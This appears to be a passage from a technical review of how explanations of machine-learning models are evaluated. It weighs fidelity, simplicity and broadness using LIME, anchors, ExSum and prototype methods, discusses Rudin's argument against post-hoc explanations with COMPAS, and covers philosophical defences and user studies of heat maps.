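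### Scoring a set of explanations

Several narrow rules can together cover many inputs if they overlap little. Two rules that each cover 40% of inputs could together cover anything from 40% to 80%. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of anchors that covers as many inputs as possible. For one of the rearrest models, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of inputs on average, while ten selected anchors together covered about 50%.

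Attributions are harder to score, because a list of numbers for one input doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, ask readers to write their generalisations down as rules. For a text model, each rule picks out some words and gives a range in which their attributions should fall. Three scores assess it:

- Coverage is the share of words to which the rule applies.
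- Validity is the share of those words whose attributions fall in the range.
- Sharpness is, roughly, the probability that a randomly chosen attribution would fall outside the range.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48, the highest of any word. A reader might conclude that more positive words, such as "flawless", always score at least 0.48.

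| Generalisation | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words more positive than "memorable" score 0.48 to 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| The same words score −0.01 to 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |
| Nine rules for different kinds of word, combined | 100% | 89.4% | 26.2% |

The first rule is almost always wrong. The second is usually right, but only because its range is so wide that a random word's attribution would fall within it 71% of the time. The nine combined rules have the same weakness, since random attributions would satisfy them about 74% of the time.

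Full coverage is easy to get, because anyone can add a final rule that applies to all the remaining words and allows any attribution. That rule would have perfect validity but no sharpness, so a reader needs all three scores. But validity compares the rules with SHAP values rather than with the model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure fidelity, and a set of rules could perfectly summarise misleading attributions.

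### Examples that represent a class

For explanations that consist of examples, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose one formula for fidelity and one for broadness. Let y* be the prediction to explain and let the explanation contain N examples:

non-representativeness = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(y*, f(x)), summed over the examples x

diversity = (1/(2N)) · Σ d(x, x′), summed over all pairs of different examples

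Here ℓ measures how far the model's output for an example is from y*, and d is the distance between two inputs. Low non-representativeness means the examples get the prediction they are supposed to illustrate. High diversity means they differ a lot from one another.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from Rotated MNIST, a dataset in which the digits appear at various angles. The network's accuracy was 92%. They used three methods to choose six prototypes for each digit, and averaged the scores over the ten digits.

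| Score | K-medoids | MMD | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-representativeness | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 8.81 | 9.59 | 11.01 |

The K-medoids prototypes were the most faithful but the least varied. Their 4s had fairly thin strokes and an open top, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the network needs those features to recognise a 4. One of the MMD prototypes for 4 had a closed top, so an open top isn't necessary. The ProtoDash prototypes suggested that the network might confuse 4 with 5, or 7 with 2.

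ProtoDash's high diversity probably doesn't make its explanation the broadest. If ℓ is cross-entropy, a common measure of error, a score of 0.70 means the network typically gave the intended digit a probability of only about 50%. Such examples can help a developer find the network's mistakes, but they don't show how varied its confident 4s are. A random selection of all ten digits might be even more diverse, but it wouldn't explain the class "4". Diversity is therefore a reasonable measure of broadness only among sets with similarly low non-representativeness.

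The diversity score also grows with the number of examples, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N while the formula divides only by 2N. Two examples that are 4 units apart score 2, counting the pair in both orders. Adding a third example, 4 units from each of the others, raises the score to 4, although the typical distance hasn't changed. The comparison in the table is fair because every method chose six prototypes per digit, and it implies that ProtoDash's prototypes were about 25% further apart than those of K-medoids. Dividing by the number of pairs instead of 2N would make sets of different sizes comparable.

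### Changing the rest of the input

A lower effective complexity also means that more of the input can vary, because fewer features must stay fixed. In the test on a news excerpt, fixing six words chosen using integrated gradients preserved the network's prediction about as often as fixing 17 chosen using saliency.

The excerpt was about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea, who denied breaching Zimbabwe's security laws. For integrated gradients, the fixed words included "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching", while random words replaced most of the others.

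Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that integrated gradients gave the most general explanation, but this rests on one excerpt. The similar success rates add little support because, by definition, each method's fixed words keep the expected error below the same tolerance. The three methods should therefore keep the prediction about equally often. Some of the preserved predictions could also be due to chance, so it would help to know how often the network predicts the same topic when every word is random.

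Tolerance of change is also different from coverage. Fixing six words allows an enormous number of altered texts, but nearly all of them are nonsense. Few real news stories mention both a coup and Equatorial Guinea, so a rule based on these words would cover very little real news.

### Joining separate observations

An explanation can also be broad because it shows how apparently separate facts are connected. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, define this mathematically. For an explanation H and observations x1, …, xn:

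co-explanation = log [ p(x1, …, xn | H) / (p(x1 | H) · … · p(xn | H)) ]

unification = the expected value of co-explanation if H is true

The numerator is the probability that H gives the whole set of observations. The denominator is the probability the set would have if the observations were independent. Co-explanation depends on the actual observations, but people can calculate unification before they have any data.

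Suppose the lender's model refuses two applicants who work for the same company. One explanation is that the model treats all of the company's staff alike, with an even chance beforehand of refusing them all or approving them all. Another is that it decides each case separately, with an even chance each time. Under both explanations, each refusal has a probability of 1/2, but the pair of refusals has a probability of 1/2 under the first and 1/4 under the second. Using logarithms to base 2, the first has a co-explanation of log(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit and the second has 0. The first is also easier to refute, since it can't be true if the model approves one applicant and refuses the other.

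High coverage doesn't guarantee unification. "The model refuses everyone" applies to every applicant, but it makes each refusal certain on its own, so knowing about one refusal doesn't help predict another. Its co-explanation is therefore log 1 = 0. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that co-explanation is zero whenever an explanation makes the observations certain.

### Whether people look for broad explanations

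Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested whether explaining leads people to find broader patterns. They showed participants eight alien robots from two categories. Body shape was easy to notice but gave the right category for only six robots. All eight could be sorted correctly by whether their feet were pointed or flat, but this pattern was harder to spot because each robot's feet had a different shape. Some participants explained why robots belonged to their categories, while others did a comparison task.

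| Comparison task | Explainers who found the foot rule | Others who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Think aloud about two robots that fit the body-shape rule | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Think aloud about two robots that broke the body-shape rule | 26 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Study the robots freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Paying attention to feet wasn't enough to find the rule, because participants who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained them. Explaining seems to make people look for a pattern that fits every case. Even so, most explainers didn't find the rule, and the describers remembered most of the robots better.

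Looking for a broad pattern can be harmful if the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation*, gave 240 people up to 15 rounds to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories. One category was for cold climates and the other for warm ones, but for half the participants, two vehicles broke this pattern. Everyone could still get a perfect score by memorising the vehicles' colours, which were all different. Among participants who saw exceptions, 52% of those who explained never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Someone trying to explain a lender's decisions might settle on rule B and overlook the 20 exceptions, although neither study used machine-learning models.

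People also treat confirmed and unconfirmed predictions differently. Lombrozo's review describes a study in which people thought a disease was a better explanation if it accounted for three observed symptoms instead of one, even when they knew the patient had the disease. But Lombrozo and Vasilyeva's *Causal Explanation* describes experiments in which people preferred a disease that predicted only the observed symptom to one that also predicted an effect nobody had tested for. They judged the first disease more likely even when both were equally common, possibly because they assumed the test would come back normal, since abnormal results are rare.

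The main benefit of a broad explanation of a model is that it makes untested predictions, since readers want to know what the model will do with new inputs. If people rate an explanation lower for making such predictions, their ratings will be a poor measure of how broad it is.

### Broadness without simplicity

Broadness and simplicity sometimes improve together. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call an explanation with low effective complexity both simple and broad, because it has fewer features for the reader to absorb and leaves more of the input free to change. Removing a condition from a rule also shortens it, and can increase its coverage but never reduce it.

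When two rules have different conditions, the one with fewer conditions doesn't necessarily apply more broadly. "The applicant is a lighthouse keeper" has only one condition, but it might cover one applicant in 1,000, while a rule with three conditions could cover 400 of those 1,000.

A long list of rules can also have wide coverage without being readable. Zhou and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether two questions have the same meaning, and summarised its attributions by giving each word its own range. The summary had more than 2,000 rules and covered 82% of the words in new questions. They also wrote 11 rules by hand, using general categories such as words that appear in both questions. These rules covered every word and had a validity of 90%, compared with 84% for the long list, at about the same sharpness. The right categories can therefore make an explanation simpler and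 broader, but finding them took about three hours of human work.

Unification and simplicity do not always occur together either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe some explanations that are parsimonious but disjointed, with a simple, separate cause for each fact. Others are unified but elaborate, like conspiracy theories, which connect everything through many hidden relations. An explanation of the lender's model would be unified but elaborate if it traced every refusal to one hidden factor but needed a different special assumption for each case.

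## Trading fidelity against simplicity and broadness

The explanation with the highest fidelity is often not the simplest or the broadest, so a developer has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another. Some methods build that decision into a formula.

### Adding the criteria into one score

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

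G is a family of simple models g, such as linear models or decision trees. The loss L measures how badly g matches the model f near x, where the weights π define what counts as near. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. A more complicated g is chosen over a simpler one only if it lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

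The formula therefore needs an exchange rate between loss and complexity. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one for training simple models directly on data:

share of training cases misclassified + λ · size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the model gets an extra term only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The same formula works for a surrogate if the developer counts disagreements with the complex model instead of disagreements with the true labels.

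The exchange rate can determine the winner. In the handwritten-digit test by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, K-medoids chose the most faithful prototypes and ProtoDash the most diverse, with MMD between them on both scores. A developer could combine those scores as diversity − w · non-representativeness, where w is the price of lost fidelity:

| Method | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 8.77 | 8.69 | 8.61 |
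| MMD | 9.29 | 8.69 | 8.09 |
| ProtoDash | 10.31 | 8.91 | 7.51 |

ProtoDash scores best when w is below about 3.33, and K-medoids scores best when w is above that. MMD is not the best for any w, although it is more faithful than ProtoDash and more diverse than K-medoids. Moving from K-medoids to MMD gains 3.0 units of diversity for each unit of non-representativeness added, and moving from MMD to ProtoDash gains 3.55, so if the first move is worthwhile, the second is too.

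A developer would probably struggle to justify choosing 3 over 4 here, because diversity is measured as a distance between images and non-representativeness as a prediction error. Rudin's λ is easier to set, since people can at least discuss how many percentage points of error a rule is worth.

### Limits, and methods that no other method beats

For text, LIME's penalty is zero for explanations of up to K words and infinite for longer ones, so it acts as a limit. Using fewer than K words doesn't improve an explanation's score, and no gain in fidelity can justify using more. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest making K as large as the user can handle, perhaps with different values for different inputs, but they used a constant. Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME selects them with lasso, a regression method that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits the weights. The result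 may not be the most faithful explanation of that length.

The anchors method also uses a limit, but on fidelity. It requires a minimum precision and then maximises coverage. A limit can pick out options that no weighted sum would choose. If the developer caps non-representativeness at 0.5, which rules out ProtoDash, and then maximises diversity, the best option is MMD. A limit makes most sense when the situation sets it, such as a credit-denial notice with room for two reasons. Otherwise it can be arbitrary. With a minimum precision of 95%, an anchor estimated at 94.9% would be rejected in favour of one at 95.1%, even if the rejected anchor covered ten times as many cases.

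A developer can also put off the choice by plotting every method, with one axis per criterion, and discarding any method that another dominates. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining methods form the Pareto front, which includes all three prototype methods.

In the test on a news excerpt, the front is smaller:

| Method | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Effective complexity (lower is better) |
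|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 17 |
| Input times gradient | 0.35 | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 |

Both other methods dominate saliency. The choice between those two depends on whether it matters more to rank individual words well or to find a small group of words that preserves the prediction. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say that depends on the task and the user.

The front also depends on which criteria the developer includes. Adding the test with random replacement words as a third criterion would put saliency back on the front, because saliency preserved the prediction one or two percentage points more often than the other methods. As the developer adds criteria, almost every method ends up best at something, so the plot rules out very few methods.

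### Choosing the features before the method

An explanation method can give very different explanations depending on the features it uses. LIME could explain a loan decision in terms of exact income, income bands or a score calculated from income. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore split an explanation method into a feature extractor, which they compare to an alphabet, and the explainability method proper, which they compare to a grammar. They argue that each part affects fidelity, simplicity and broadness independently.

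They evaluate the extractor with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Z) = Σ p(x, z) · log [p(x, z) / (p(x) · p(z))]

X stands for the original features, Z for the extracted ones and Y for the model's prediction. A low I(X, Z) means the extractor discards information, so many different inputs share one description, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count as simple and broad. A high I(Z, Y) means the extracted features still carry the information needed to work out the prediction, which a faithful explanation requires. The ideal extractor would keep only that information.

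For example, suppose applicants have one of eight equally common income levels, and a lender approves the top four.

| Extracted feature | I(X, Z) | I(Z, Y) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact level | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Lower half or upper half | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Odd-numbered or even-numbered level | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The exact level, renamed with an arbitrary code | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The measures correctly favour the split into halves. But they give the first and last rows the same scores, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible scrambling of the features. "Level 6" and "code QX" identify the same applicants, yet only the first gives a reader any idea of how much they earn. Mutual information can measure how much an extractor discards, but not whether people can read what is left, and readability is usually the reason for extracting features.

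### LIME and the Avila Bible

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the extractor's effect on LIME with data about the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript written by 12 copyists. The task is to identify the copyist of each sample from ten rescaled features that describe the layout and writing. They trained a decision tree with at most five levels, which kept its rules short enough to compare with LIME's output. The tree was right only 60.38% of the time on test data.

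They then explained why the tree had assigned one sample to copyist 7. The tree was wrong about the copyist, but this doesn't affect the test, because a faithful explanation has to describe the tree's reasons whether they are good or bad. The tree chooses copyist 7 if either of these rules holds:

- Intercolumnar distance is above −0.10, upper margin is above −0.03, lower margin is above 0.17, exploitation is at most 0.05 and row number is at most 0.84.
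- Intercolumnar distance is above −0.10, exploitation is between 0.05 and 0.73, row number is below 0.84 and peak number is above 1.11.

The sample had an intercolumnar distance of 0.20, an exploitation of 0.41, a row number of −0.99 and a peak number of 2.09, so it satisfied the second rule. It failed the first because its exploitation was too high and its upper margin, at −0.35, was too low.

LIME explained the prediction with three sets of features:

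- The identity set kept the ten original values.
- The random set replaced three randomly chosen features with −10, far outside their normal range. For this sample, one of the three was intercolumnar distance, which appears in both rules.
- The entropy set replaced each value with a band, using cut-offs from small decision trees trained on one feature at a time. An exploitation of 0.41 became "between 0.33 and 0.71".

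The scores below are averages over 50 runs. R² is LIME's own measure of how well its linear model matched the tree's probability for copyist 7.

| Feature set | R² | I(X, Z) | I(Z, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.13 | 8.80 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.39 | 3.70 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

With the identity set, LIME ranked the six features in the tree's rules above the other four, and correctly showed which values counted for copyist 7 and which against. It also ranked those six features highest with the entropy set. The random set had by far the best R², but with it upper margin fell to ninth place and, worse according to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, LIME gave incorrect signs, confusing evidence for copyist 7 with evidence against.

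Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested that developers could use LIME's estimate of its own faithfulness to choose between families of explanations. Here, developers who did so would have chosen the explanation that least matched the tree's rules.

### Whether the scores or fidelity itself failed

The mutual-information scores don't reveal the problem either, since the random set also ranks first on I(Z, Y), with 0.51 to the identity set's 0.49. That gap must be due to estimation error. By the data processing inequality, processing X can't create new information about Y, so I(Z, Y) can't exceed I(X, Y). The identity set leaves X unchanged, so its score should be the maximum.

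The error may be much larger than the gap of 0.02, because overwriting features that the tree uses should lower the true value. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez used an estimator based on distances between neighbouring samples, and averaging over 50 runs doesn't remove any bias it has. The 8.80 for I(X, Z) is also doubtful, because the mutual information between X and itself is infinite for truly continuous features, so a finite estimate partly reflects the number of samples.

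Even perfect estimates of mutual information would have limited use here, because mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, whereas LIME explained one sample. A feature set can preserve most of the information on average and still lose the one value that determined the prediction for that sample.

The experiment shows that R² was a bad measure of fidelity. The explanation with the highest R² was the worst because it got the signs wrong, which made it false about the tree and so unfaithful in the ordinary sense. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that fidelity isn't enough.

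LIME makes its altered copies from whichever features it is given, so the three R² scores come from different tests. R² compares the error with how much the tree's output varies across the copies. An average squared error of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.09 if the variance is 0.055, but 0.39 if the variance is 0.082. A higher score may therefore mean only that the output varied more. LIME may also have been explaining a different prediction from the original one. An intercolumnar distance of −10 fails both rules, so if the tree received that value, it would not have chosen copyist 7.

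Second, all three scores are low. The best one leaves 61% of the variation unexplained, unsurprisingly, since a straight line poorly approximates a rule that requires exploitation to lie between two values. Showing that fidelity is insufficient requires an explanation that is true but unhelpful, such as the tautology or the complete list of parameters, and the Avila experiment doesn't contain one.

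If fidelity means only agreement with the model's outputs on LIME's altered copies, the random set did have the most fidelity. The case then shows that agreement on outputs doesn't guarantee a correct account of why the model produced them.

### Rudin's case against imperfect explanations

Rudin argues that developers can't give up any fidelity when a model is used for high-stakes decisions. Rudin says explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

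The first part of this argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, such as global surrogates. It doesn't apply to partial explanations, such as an anchor with 100% precision, which is true without being equivalent to the model.

The 90% argument is also weaker if the user can run the model, because they can then check whether the surrogate agrees with it about a particular applicant. But that only checks the outputs, and Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can match the model's outputs while using different features.

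Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate could predict the scores well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even though COMPAS doesn't work that way. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

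Rudin's remedy is to use a model that people can read, so that the explanation and the model are the same thing. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
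4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on these data. In such a case, we don't need to trade fidelity for simplicity. Rudin proposes that the law could forbid companies from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least require them to report how accurate interpretable models are.

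Rudin concedes that interpretable models can be hard to build. Finding the best short rule list is a difficult computational problem, although CORELS solved this one in under a minute. Developers also need to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful features, and many organisations don't have people with the right training. In computer vision, where neural networks have a large advantage, even defining interpretability is harder. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box but says she has never found such an application. COMPAS is an unusual black box because its formula is secret rather than too complicated to understand. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published the formula.

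*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that many interesting real-world problems can't be adequately modelled with algorithms that are interpretable from the start. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. If that is right, doctors who refused post-hoc explanations would still have to use the opaque model, but without any explanation of it.

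Interpretable models can also need explaining. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off a decision tree or rule list can contain any number of redundant conditions. For a 30-year-old with five prior offences, following Rudin's list gives three reasons for predicting an arrest: the person isn't a male aged 18 to 20, isn't a 21-to-23-year-old with two or three priors, and has more than three priors. The last reason is enough, because the first two rules also predict an arrest. A reader can spot this in a list of three rules but might not in a list of thirty. Making the model its own explanation guarantees fidelity but not simplicity. *No silver bullet* recommends computing explanations with no redundant conditions, which can be done efficiently for trees and lists.

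### Who bears the errors

Rudin's surrogate with 90% agreement could be almost harmless or very harmful, depending on which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Suppose a lender's model approves half of the applicants in each of two equally large groups. Two surrogates imitate the model, and their only mistakes are refusing people it approves.

| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Agreement with the model |
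|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| First surrogate | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Second surrogate | 50% | 30% | 90% |

The surrogates have equal fidelity on average, but an auditor who used the second would conclude that the lender discriminates against group B. A surrogate could also hide real discrimination. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, the gap between the groups' approval rates in the surrogate, minus the same gap in the model, equals the difference between the groups' average errors. These errors are signed, so wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals within a group cancel out.

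Tests of two types of model and four explanation methods, on datasets about income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending, found that fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups. For a disadvantaged group, it could be as much as 21% below the average. Training the surrogates to balance the groups reduced the differences in some settings but didn't eliminate them. In a simulation, larger differences in fidelity could lead to less equal accuracy in the decisions that people made with the explanations.

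This supports Rudin's warning and makes it more specific. A developer who gives up 10% of fidelity for a simpler explanation should find out where the errors occur and tell users, even though a minimum of 90% overall fidelity requires neither.

### What scientists may leave out or distort

Many useful scientific theories are false in some respect. Philosophers call a deliberate distortion in a theory an idealisation, and several have defended post-hoc explanations by comparing them to idealisations. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that falsehood alone can't be the problem with these explanations, and uses two examples to show what else might be.

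The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they didn't interact. A more accurate equation for the relationship between pressure p, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n is

pV / (nRT) = 1 + B·(n/V) + C·(n/V)² + …

where R is a constant and the terms with B, C and so on correct for interactions. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. When the gas is thin, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish, so the distortion shows correctly that interactions hardly matter. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists use a different law.

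The second example is the Dutch public health institute's model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the 5 km limit.

Both models contain falsehoods, but only the second distorts something that affects the answer. Sullivan borrows a rule from one philosophical account of idealisation, that a model may distort only what makes no difference to what it explains. On this view, the ideal gas law remains useful even to someone who has the full equation, because it separates the factors that matter from those that don't.

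The linear surrogate 0.15 + 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.4·x3 fails this test as an explanation of the earlier small model, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3. Its coefficient for x3 is exactly right, but it implies that removing x1 always lowers the score by 0.3. The true drop is 0 when x2 is present and 0.6 when it isn't. The surrogate shouldn't distort this, because whether one feature can replace the other affects the prediction. If the model also had a term 0.001·x4, the surrogate could safely ignore it, unless an applicant's score was within 0.001 of the cut-off.

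Sullivan applies the same rule to leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations, concludes that both are subject to "idealization failure", and suggests remedies. Sullivan and Rudin therefore agree that many existing explanations are inadequate, but they disagree about whether a better approximation could be adequate.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also treats approximate scientific models as the closest analogue of most post-hoc explanations, but it identifies another weakness in the comparison. Scientists need to know where their models hold, and they distinguish the properties a model shares with its target from those it lacks and those they haven't yet checked. According to the paper, researchers in explainable AI generally avoid testing their approximations this way or fully describing where they apply. An engineer can look up the pressures at which the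 ideal gas law fails, but a refused applicant who receives five LIME weights usually has no way to look up where those weights stop being accurate.

### Recent defences of post-hoc explanation

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, relaxes the demand for truth further than Sullivan does. In philosophy of science, an explanation is normally factive, meaning that both it and what it explains must be true. Páez argues that the explanations AI researchers produce are too different from scientific explanations to be judged as such, and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. Idealised models and thought experiments can help people understand something even though they are literally false.

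*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) starts from the same dilemma as Rudin. A fully accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simpler one must be partly false. Oh's solution is "bounded factivity", which requires an explanation to be true within limits its users know about. Oh also argues that interpretable models have no special status, because they simplify the world just as post-hoc explanations simplify a model.

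That comparison is flawed when someone wants to know why a model made a decision. If an interpretable model refuses a loan, its rules are the real reason for the refusal, however badly they describe the applicant's finances. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about both the applicant's finances and the reason for the refusal. The comparison works better for scientists, who want to learn about the world and have to test the result either way.

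Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue and used several post-hoc methods to see what the models relied on. The best model focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures instead of the beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. The methods also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue directly and found that, in people with diabetes, clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The explanation suggested what to measure, but the evidence came from the measurements, which would have been just as good if the explanation had misdescribed the model.

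Oh concedes that this is only one case, and that nobody has turned bounded factivity into measurable criteria. Without such criteria, a developer can't tell whether an explanation is within its bounds. In their later paper, Oh and Jin also limit the approach to suggesting how a phenomenon might work, rather than establishing how it does.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue from practical results. They cite a study in which radiologists identified lung lesions on X-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system highlighted parts of the image than when it gave only its prediction. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley et al. add that patients and colleagues rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts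 reached their judgements.

A 4.7-point improvement is a good reason to show the highlighting, but it isn't evidence that the highlighting was faithful. Highlighting can help a radiologist just by directing attention to the right part of the lung, whether or not the model used that part. But a false reason is of little use to an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal. Hatherley and colleagues accept that in some studies teams did worse with explanations than without them, and that explanations can encourage people to rely too much on a system. They call post-hoc explanation a useful tool but not a "silver bullet".

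Giving up on fidelity altogether creates a different problem. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which describes explanations designed for a system that identifies fake reviews, questions whether an explanation is good only insofar as it reflects the model's internal causes. But it also warns against "human-friendly stories" that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

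### Truth as a ceiling on understanding

Saatsi distinguishes an explanation's factive power (how much true explanatory information it contains) from its pragmatic power (how much understanding people can get from it). This distinction helps to settle what a simplification can contribute. Saatsi holds that idealisations add only pragmatic power. On this view, a falsehood never explains anything itself, but it can make the true information around it easier to use.

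Saatsi's example is the rainbow. The Lorentz–Mie theory gives an exact solution for light scattered by perfectly spherical raindrops, so it contains the answers to all questions about such an idealised rainbow, but they are hard to see in the mathematics. An approximate method makes the important features clear, even though it treats light as rays, which conflicts with the exact wave theory. Physicists understand the rainbow better with the approximation than with the exact theory alone.

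The exact theory is like a complete list of a network's parameters, and the approximation is like a good post-hoc explanation. Physicists can compare their approximation with the exact solution to see where it fails, but users of a post-hoc explanation can do the same only if someone has run the model on enough relevant inputs.

Saatsi also argues that the true information in an account limits how much anyone can understand from it. If this is right, no amount of simplicity can make up for missing truth. Yet a weighted sum of fidelity and simplicity allows that trade. With a large enough penalty for complexity, the best explanation under LIME's general formula would have no features, however badly it matched the model. It is safer to require a minimum of fidelity first and then look for the simplest or broadest explanation that meets it. The minimum should apply to the questions the reader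 will ask, such as whether a higher income would have changed the decision, because an explanation can agree with the model on 90% of cases and still answer that question wrongly.

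## Whether faithful explanations help people predict a model

A developer who sets a minimum fidelity score assumes that people learn more from explanations that score higher. Researchers have tested this by having people study explanations of a model and then predict its outputs on new inputs. These predictions are better evidence than people's opinions of the explanations, because someone who has misunderstood the model will tend to predict its outputs badly, even if they found the explanations satisfying.

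### Learning to predict an image classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures.

One group saw only the pictures and the classifier's answers. Six other groups also saw heat maps while they studied, and each group's maps came from a different attribution method. As a control, another group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, computed without the classifier, because any heat map might make people pay closer attention. Nobody saw a map while predicting, since a map can reveal the classifier's answer without helping people understand how it works.

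There were three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves. The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and people had to discover this bias.
- Leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The classifier used fine details such as veins and edges.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

In the two animal tasks, half of the pictures were ones the classifier got wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.

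Colin and colleagues define the utility of a method after K training pictures as

utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = f(x))

where f(x) is the classifier's answer, ψ_K(x) is the prediction of someone who trained with explanations, and ψ_0(x) is the prediction of someone who trained on the same pictures without them. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall utility combines the three rounds, and the published figures match the ratio of average accuracies. On huskies and wolves, for example, people averaged 61.6% without explanations and 82.5% after studying Grad-CAM maps, which gives 1.34.

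| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no explanation. None of the methods helped with foxes.

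The best method depended on the task. Plain gradients did poorly on huskies and wolves but tied for best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that resolution explains the difference. A plain gradient can pick out the vein of a leaf, but it breaks a large patch of snow into scattered specks that are hard to see as a pattern. Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it comes from one of the network's last layers, so it suits snow better than veins.

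### What the test shows about fidelity

Colin and colleagues then compared utility with each method's deletion score, which measures how fast the classifier's score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. The relation between better deletion scores and utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. An insertion score and a correlation measure called μFidelity did not predict utility any better.

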